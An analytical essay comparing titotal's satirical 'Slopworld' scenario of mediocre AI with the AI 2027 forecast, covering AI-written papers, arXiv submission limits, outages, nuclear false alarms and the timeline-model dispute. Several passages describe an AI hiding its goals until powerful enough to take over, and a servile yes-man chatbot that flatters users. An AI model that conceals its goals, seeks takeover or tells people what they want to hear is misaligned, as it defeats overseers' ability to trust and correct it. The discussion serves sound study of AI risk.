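In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched the abstracts of about 15 million biomedical papers for words such as "delves", which suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. They compared the frequency of these words with what earlier years would have predicted, and concluded that authors had used an LLM on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The true share could be higher, because an author can use an LLM without adopting these words. Many of the authors who used one may only have wanted better English.

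Later in 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, checked about 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It classified 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated, but only about 1% of the submitted papers. Unlike the court database, this study covered every review, so it gives the share that were AI-generated, subject to the detector's mistakes. It does not show that the AI reviews were worse than the hurried human ones they replaced. In the story the journals adopt AI reviewing as a policy, whereas ICLR had not asked for AI reviews, and individual reviewers seem to have used AI on their own to save time.

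The rise in volume is easiest to see at arXiv, the free archive where scientists in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions doubled in about eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

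arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. Singh (2025) notes that from the end of October 2025 it accepted review articles and position papers in computer science only if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. According to Gault (2026), it began in January to require an endorsement from an established author for newcomers, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. On 1 October 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect from authors who use advanced AI.

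Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors. Gault reports him saying that they submit many low-quality papers and take up so much of the moderators' time that good papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv has also seen more "thin papers of narrow scope", more cases of authors cutting one study into several papers, and more dense papers written by AI.

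Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the free time of volunteers. She argues that a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. She has a point, since the limit applies to an author with three good papers as much as to one with three bad ones. But readers, like moderators, have limited time, and faster writing doesn't give them more of it.

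The limit did not bring the total down at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October. That was 4% more than in September, but only about 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. One month is too little to show whether the limit is working. Most authors never submit more than two papers a month, and a group of co-authors could take turns submitting.

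None of these figures measures how much of the extra material is worthless. AI has also helped to produce important mathematics, as titotal has acknowledged, and some of the new papers must be good work that would otherwise have taken years. arXiv can measure the burden on the people who check papers, and it has responded by protecting them, which is roughly the opposite of what the journals do in the story.

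### Outages and prescriptions

In the story, blackouts and plane crashes come after companies fire the people who understood the systems. A run of real failures in November 2026 looked rather similar. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported outages between 11 and 17 November at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

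The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. There was an indirect link, however, because AI has become good at finding security flaws, and organisations hurrying to fix them can break something else. The director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the security agency's outage.

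If that is right, the trouble came from AI that did its job too well for the people downstream to keep up, which is a real danger but not one caused by mediocre AI. The aviation authority also responded to a fault by keeping planes on the ground, whereas in the story they crash. A cluster of outages in one week proves very little, since large computer systems failed long before LLMs and some weeks will be worse than others by chance. Official explanations given within days may also be incomplete.

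Utah offers an example of a more careful way to introduce AI. On 5 October 2026 a pilot began there in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne medicine to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, described how supervision loosens in stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
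2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so a wrong choice should rarely do serious harm. Someone also reviews every early decision, including the good ones, so errors in the pilot can be compared with the total number of decisions, which most news about AI leaves out.

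After 100 patients without a dangerous mistake, the state can be 95% confident only that the AI's rate of such mistakes is below about 3%. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with probability p for each patient, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit is about 0.6%. In general, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases, provided that later patients resemble the earlier ones and physicians notice the mistakes. Limits like these may be low enough for acne cream, but they would not be for a drug that can kill.

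### False alarms of nuclear attack

The nuclear warning system at the end of titotal's story relies on the same kind of test record, for a far more dangerous purpose. In the commentary, titotal cited real military uses of AI, such as Israel's selection of targets in Gaza, but said armies were a long way from letting ChatGPT launch nuclear weapons.

Official policy supports keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help commanders make decisions under time pressure but must never make those decisions for them. The next month, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control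 the decision to use nuclear weapons. A later government can drop the US promise or the joint affirmation, and neither bans AI from warning systems. A human could therefore keep full control of the launch and still act on a false warning that AI had helped to produce.

This nearly happened without AI. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and reported it as one. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the glare of rocket engines.

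Like the story's balloons, the clouds were harmless, but the system failed to recognise them. Petrov doubted the warning because he knew the equipment's weaknesses and had some idea of what a war would look like. Even if he had believed it, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. In Slopworld the system is connected directly to the launch controls, and nobody checks its warnings before the missiles launch. Keeping a human there would help only if that person felt able to doubt the machine, and the trial of doctors given faulty AI advice suggests that even trained people do so only some of the time.

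The balloons are also a less plausible cause of a false alarm than the clouds. American crews look for confirmation from both satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars, which track the missile. Balloons have no engines, so titotal's ending would work only if the new system also falsely detected heat, or if its designers had dropped the rule that both types of sensor must agree.

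Even if the system had no failures in the million hours (about 114 years), which is more than titotal claims, it could still produce a false alarm within ten years. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). That chance is 5% when λT is about 3. With T at one million, the 95% upper limit is therefore about three false alarms per million hours, or one every 38 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 23%.

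The true rate could be far lower, but the test could not establish that. To bring the limit down to one false alarm in 1,000 years, the developers would need about 26 million hours of testing without a false alarm. If the original test had included a single false alarm, the limit would be one every 24 years.

Besides the Soviet alarm, the United States had serious false alarms in 1979, when a training exercise got into the live system, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. These are only the ones that governments have admitted. People caught all three by checking other sensors or thinking about what they were seeing. If the system fired by itself, we would not survive a false alarm every few years.

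This arithmetic depends on the simulation matching reality. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so developers have to invent most of the attacks they test against, along with the harmless events that might resemble one. The Soviet designers had evidently not prepared for sunlight at that angle. A simulation that left it out would never have revealed the fault, even after a billion hours.

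## How likely the scenario is, compared with AI 2027

titotal gives three reasons for thinking that mediocre AI is likelier to destroy the world than superintelligence is. The story asks much less of the technology: its AI only has to be good enough to fool people, and enough people have to let it. The story also hardly depends on alignment, since a friendly AI with only our interests at heart could still get us killed by doing its job badly. It might even be more dangerous for being friendly, because people would relax around it. Finally, better AI would not necessarily end the danger. If hype grows faster than ability, people will keep giving AI jobs that it cannot do.

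titotal's doubts about the story are mostly doubts about society. The AI industry was losing a lot of money in April 2025, and titotal would not have been surprised to see investors either carry on or give up. The public already disliked technology companies and was wary of AI. titotal expected a backlash, and regulations that would make much of Vastum's business illegal, long before the plot reached its later stages. titotal thought that the turn towards oligarchy that the plot needs had begun, but was not yet strong enough to prevent this.

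### Multiplying the conditions

These doubts weaken titotal's first reason. A scenario that requires little technical progress can still depend on many social developments, and each extra condition makes it less likely. Some invented probabilities show how much this matters.

Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that AI becomes good enough to fool people. The story also needs investors to fund years of losses, governments to abolish liability, both major parties to side with the industry, the backlash to fail, and an army to connect AI to its nuclear missiles. Give each of these five a probability of 0.3 and treat them all as independent:

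0.9 × 0.3^5 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

Suppose the chance of superintelligence is only 0.2. A takeover would then also require that the AI's goals conflict with ours and that people fail to stop it, each with a probability of 0.3.

0.2 × 0.3^2 = 0.018, or 1.8%

On these numbers, takeover is about eight times as likely as Slopworld, although the technology it requires is much less likely to arrive. A lower chance of superintelligence can reverse the order. If that chance is 2% and the other numbers stay the same, the probability of takeover is slightly under 0.2%, which makes Slopworld slightly more likely. The two scenarios are equally likely when the chance of superintelligence is about 2.4%.

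Assuming independence also makes Slopworld look too unlikely. If both parties sided with the industry, they could more easily abolish liability and ignore the backlash. Suppose this has a 30% chance of happening and makes each of the other four social conditions 80% likely. The probability of Slopworld is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8^4, or about 11%. The conditions for a takeover may be linked too, since a company in a hurry is more likely both to build an AI with bad goals and to miss the signs. If building such an AI made missing the signs 80% likely, the probability of a takeover would rise to 4.8%.

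titotal would probably dislike this exercise. In forum comments, titotal complains about people who name a single figure for the chance of apocalypse and nudge it up or down with the news. titotal also has a statistical objection to ranking speculative threats. When people compare many dangers using poor estimates, the one that comes out on top is usually one they have overestimated. In one set of runs of titotal's own model of this effect, the typical overestimate was more than a hundredfold. This is a good reason to distrust high estimates of takeover, but it also makes it hard to say with any confidence that Slopworld is likelier.

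### Whether an honest AI would spoil the plot

The claim that alignment hardly matters depends on what counts as alignment. Good intentions do not help when an AI does not know it is wrong. But several of the story's disasters require an AI that is dishonest or servile as well as incompetent. A chatbot that reported its uncertainty would have told Vastum's chief executive that it could not judge whether the nuclear warning system was safe. One that considered Thom's interests as well as his instructions would have objected to the steps.

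Many alignment researchers consider these faults alignment problems. In *AI 2027*, the leading company trains its model to be honest, including not inventing citations to get better ratings from gullible people. Its researchers also worry that the model tells them what they want to hear. By that standard, Vastum's yes-man is misaligned. The safety movement in titotal's story is therefore partly right when it blames every failure on misalignment.

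To report its uncertainty, an AI needs some idea of when it is likely to be wrong, which depends on ability, and it has to tell the user, which depends more on training. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a low hallucination rate, which suggests that developers can already do a good deal of both. Vastum has little reason to use such a model, though, because it wants a bot that agrees with customers. That bot is well aligned with its maker but not with the tenants. Executives can also ignore warnings, so honest AI would prevent only some of the story's accidents. In the others, somebody would at least have had to overrule it.

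### How AI 2027 differs

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI that is especially good at AI research and uses each model to help make the next. AI 2027 measures the resulting speedup with a "progress multiplier". OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, which means it makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. By January 2027 the multiplier is three, and every researcher manages a team of AIs. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 acknowledges that faster research also reaches diminishing returns and physical limits sooner.

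AI 2027 splits into two endings when OpenBrain finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company continues for fear of losing to China. The AI wins the government's trust, takes over the economy and kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can follow and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys. Humanity survives, but a small committee has enormous power.

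| | Slopworld | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability | Below human experts in most jobs | Above all humans at all tasks |
| Cause of harm | People trust AI that makes mistakes | In the "race" ending, AI pursues its own goals |
| Institutions | Gullible, captured by industry and losing their experts | Mostly competent, but racing China |
| Speed | About ten years | A few years, with the crucial steps in 2027 |
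| Purpose | To illustrate titotal's fears | To predict as accurately as possible |

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had seen no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people. titotal read about architecture and collected news stories, which is enough for a satire but gives readers less reason to treat the sequence of events as a prediction.

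The early parts of the two scenarios are surprisingly alike. AI 2027 has unreliable agents bungling tasks in 2025, business gurus telling job seekers that familiarity with AI is the most important skill, and labourers paid to record themselves at work so that AI can learn from them. Slopworld has all of these too. In AI 2027, mediocre AI is a phase that lasts a year or two, whereas titotal imagines a society stuck in that phase.

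But slow progress need not lead to collapse. "A Medium Scenario", published in June 2025, and "Plateau", published that July by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also describe futures without superintelligence. Slopworld requires AI to stall and society to keep behaving as if it hadn't.

### The dispute over the timeline model

titotal attacked the forecast behind AI 2027's dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model starts from measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time.

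The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. They gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling therefore takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. titotal worked out the equation, which the forecasters had not published. With t in months, it is:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

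After 36 months the horizon is nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would be only 64 hours. After 45 months the term in brackets reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite, because infinitely many doublings, taking 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 months and so on, fit into 45 months.

The date when the curve reaches infinity does not depend on where it starts. A Reddit user cut the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal accepted that a curve can be a useful approximation for a while even if it eventually breaks down. But the forecasters had offered little evidence for this particular curve, and had treated the 10% figure as certain even though it strongly affected the result.

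AI 2027 cited the fact that companies now release models sooner after finishing them as support for faster growth. titotal pointed out that this is evidence against faster growth. Shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it was, because the older models had existed for longer before outsiders could test them. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The forecasters replied later in 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and admitted that a bug had made the model fit the past badly. After they addressed all the faults that titotal and another critic found, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder in this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the bug accounted for nine months of the delay.

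The AI 2027 team kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than their original weight of 45%. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards eventually. It does not show that the bend has begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, so titotal's objection to the specific curve still stands.

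The two sides also disagree about what to do with a weak model. titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model with little theory or data behind it. The forecasters reply that people cannot avoid the question, because someone who ignores forecasts and starts a long law degree is in effect betting that AI will not transform the profession soon. They have a point, but a model can make a guess look better founded than it is. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but thought it sometimes went too far in demanding that calculations match past data.

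The forecasters also described Slopworld as titotal's response to their call for alternative scenarios, and encouraged people to read it.

### Progress since the story

AI progress has not stalled in the way the scenario assumes. In April 2025 titotal pointed out that LLMs did well on easier mathematics tests but badly on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and suspected that companies were training them to pass exams. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Companies could not have trained their models on the answers to these problems, because nobody had solved them before.

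Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI, though. A computer can check a proof line by line, whereas it takes a summer to find out that a building overheats. titotal expected LLMs to struggle most in fields without quick feedback and easy checking, and success in mathematics does not refute that. Real progress could also add to the hype that titotal worries about, because someone impressed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might trust the same product with a ventilation plan. But AI that is better than the experts in a field is no longer mediocre there, so the danger lasts only as long as people keep moving it into jobs it has not mastered.

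The Remote Labor Index is a more relevant test for Vastum's business than a mathematics problem. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. At its release in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. That supported titotal's view of the AI of the time, since models with excellent exam results could do almost none of these jobs. Much stronger agents have come out since, so the score is a baseline and is weak evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

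The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has returned to its early dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the group wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now give AI between a 35% and 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

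The revised forecast doesn't vindicate the old model, which had real errors whatever happens in 2027. It is also only a forecast, and the forecasters could be wrong again. But anyone who used titotal's critique as a reason to expect slow progress read too much into it, because faults in an argument for 2027 are not evidence for a later date such as 2040.

### Voters and state laws

titotal's political doubts have held up better than the story's stall in progress. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, as the law firm WilmerHale described in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. In the story, both parties court the industry and the platforms suppress the opposition.

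The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI had decided few votes in the election outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly while groups in favour of AI safety had done well, the opposite of what happens to the safety movement in Slopworld. Transformer thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

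Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws show that the industry does not control every legislature, but they deal mainly with catastrophes caused by the most powerful models, which are closer to the dangers of AI 2027 than to those of Slopworld. None of the laws would stop Vastum from firing its architects. Building codes, disability law, professional licensing and the right to sue would do more to protect the tenants, but the story's government removes those protections.

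### titotal's later view

The mathematical breakthroughs have not changed titotal's mind about takeover. The forum comment that mentions the Millennium Prize problems, which probably dates it to late October or November 2026, also asks how many of the AI agents now loose on the internet want to conquer the world. titotal's answer was "almost zero", though titotal found it concerning that the number might not be exactly zero. titotal concluded that the pessimists' theory was "quickly being falsified in front of our very eyes".

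Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, power and their own survival. titotal argues against a strong form of it, in which every sufficiently intelligent AI becomes a megalomaniac. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues more cautiously that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough to show that AI will disempower humanity. In the Slopworld post, titotal had recommended the philosopher Thorstad's criticism of the intelligence explosion.

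Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, suspects that the idea is too vague to have made any real predictions. This is hard to reconcile with titotal's comment, because a theory that predicts nothing cannot be falsified by how agents behave. titotal criticizes the idea's defenders for switching between a weak version and a strong one. That would explain the disagreement, but then evidence against the strong version may not count against the weak one.

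The good behaviour of today's agents is reassuring only if a dangerous AI would behave worse at this stage. In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the AI hides its goals until it is powerful enough to act on them, so for a long time it looks much like a safe one. titotal can fairly ask how capable an AI must be before its behaviour changes, since the theory is hard to test if the answer is always "a little more capable than the latest model". But a takeover needs only one system, or one group of copies, with the wrong goals and enough power.

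titotal's case has therefore come to depend less on what AI can do and more on what it would try to do. In the invented calculation, raising the chance of superintelligence from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the chance of takeover from 1.8% to 8.1%. To bring it back below Slopworld's 0.2%, the chance that the AI's goals conflict with ours would have to fall from 30% to less than about 0.8%. titotal may well believe that it is that low, but the conduct of agents that people can still switch off is weak evidence for it.
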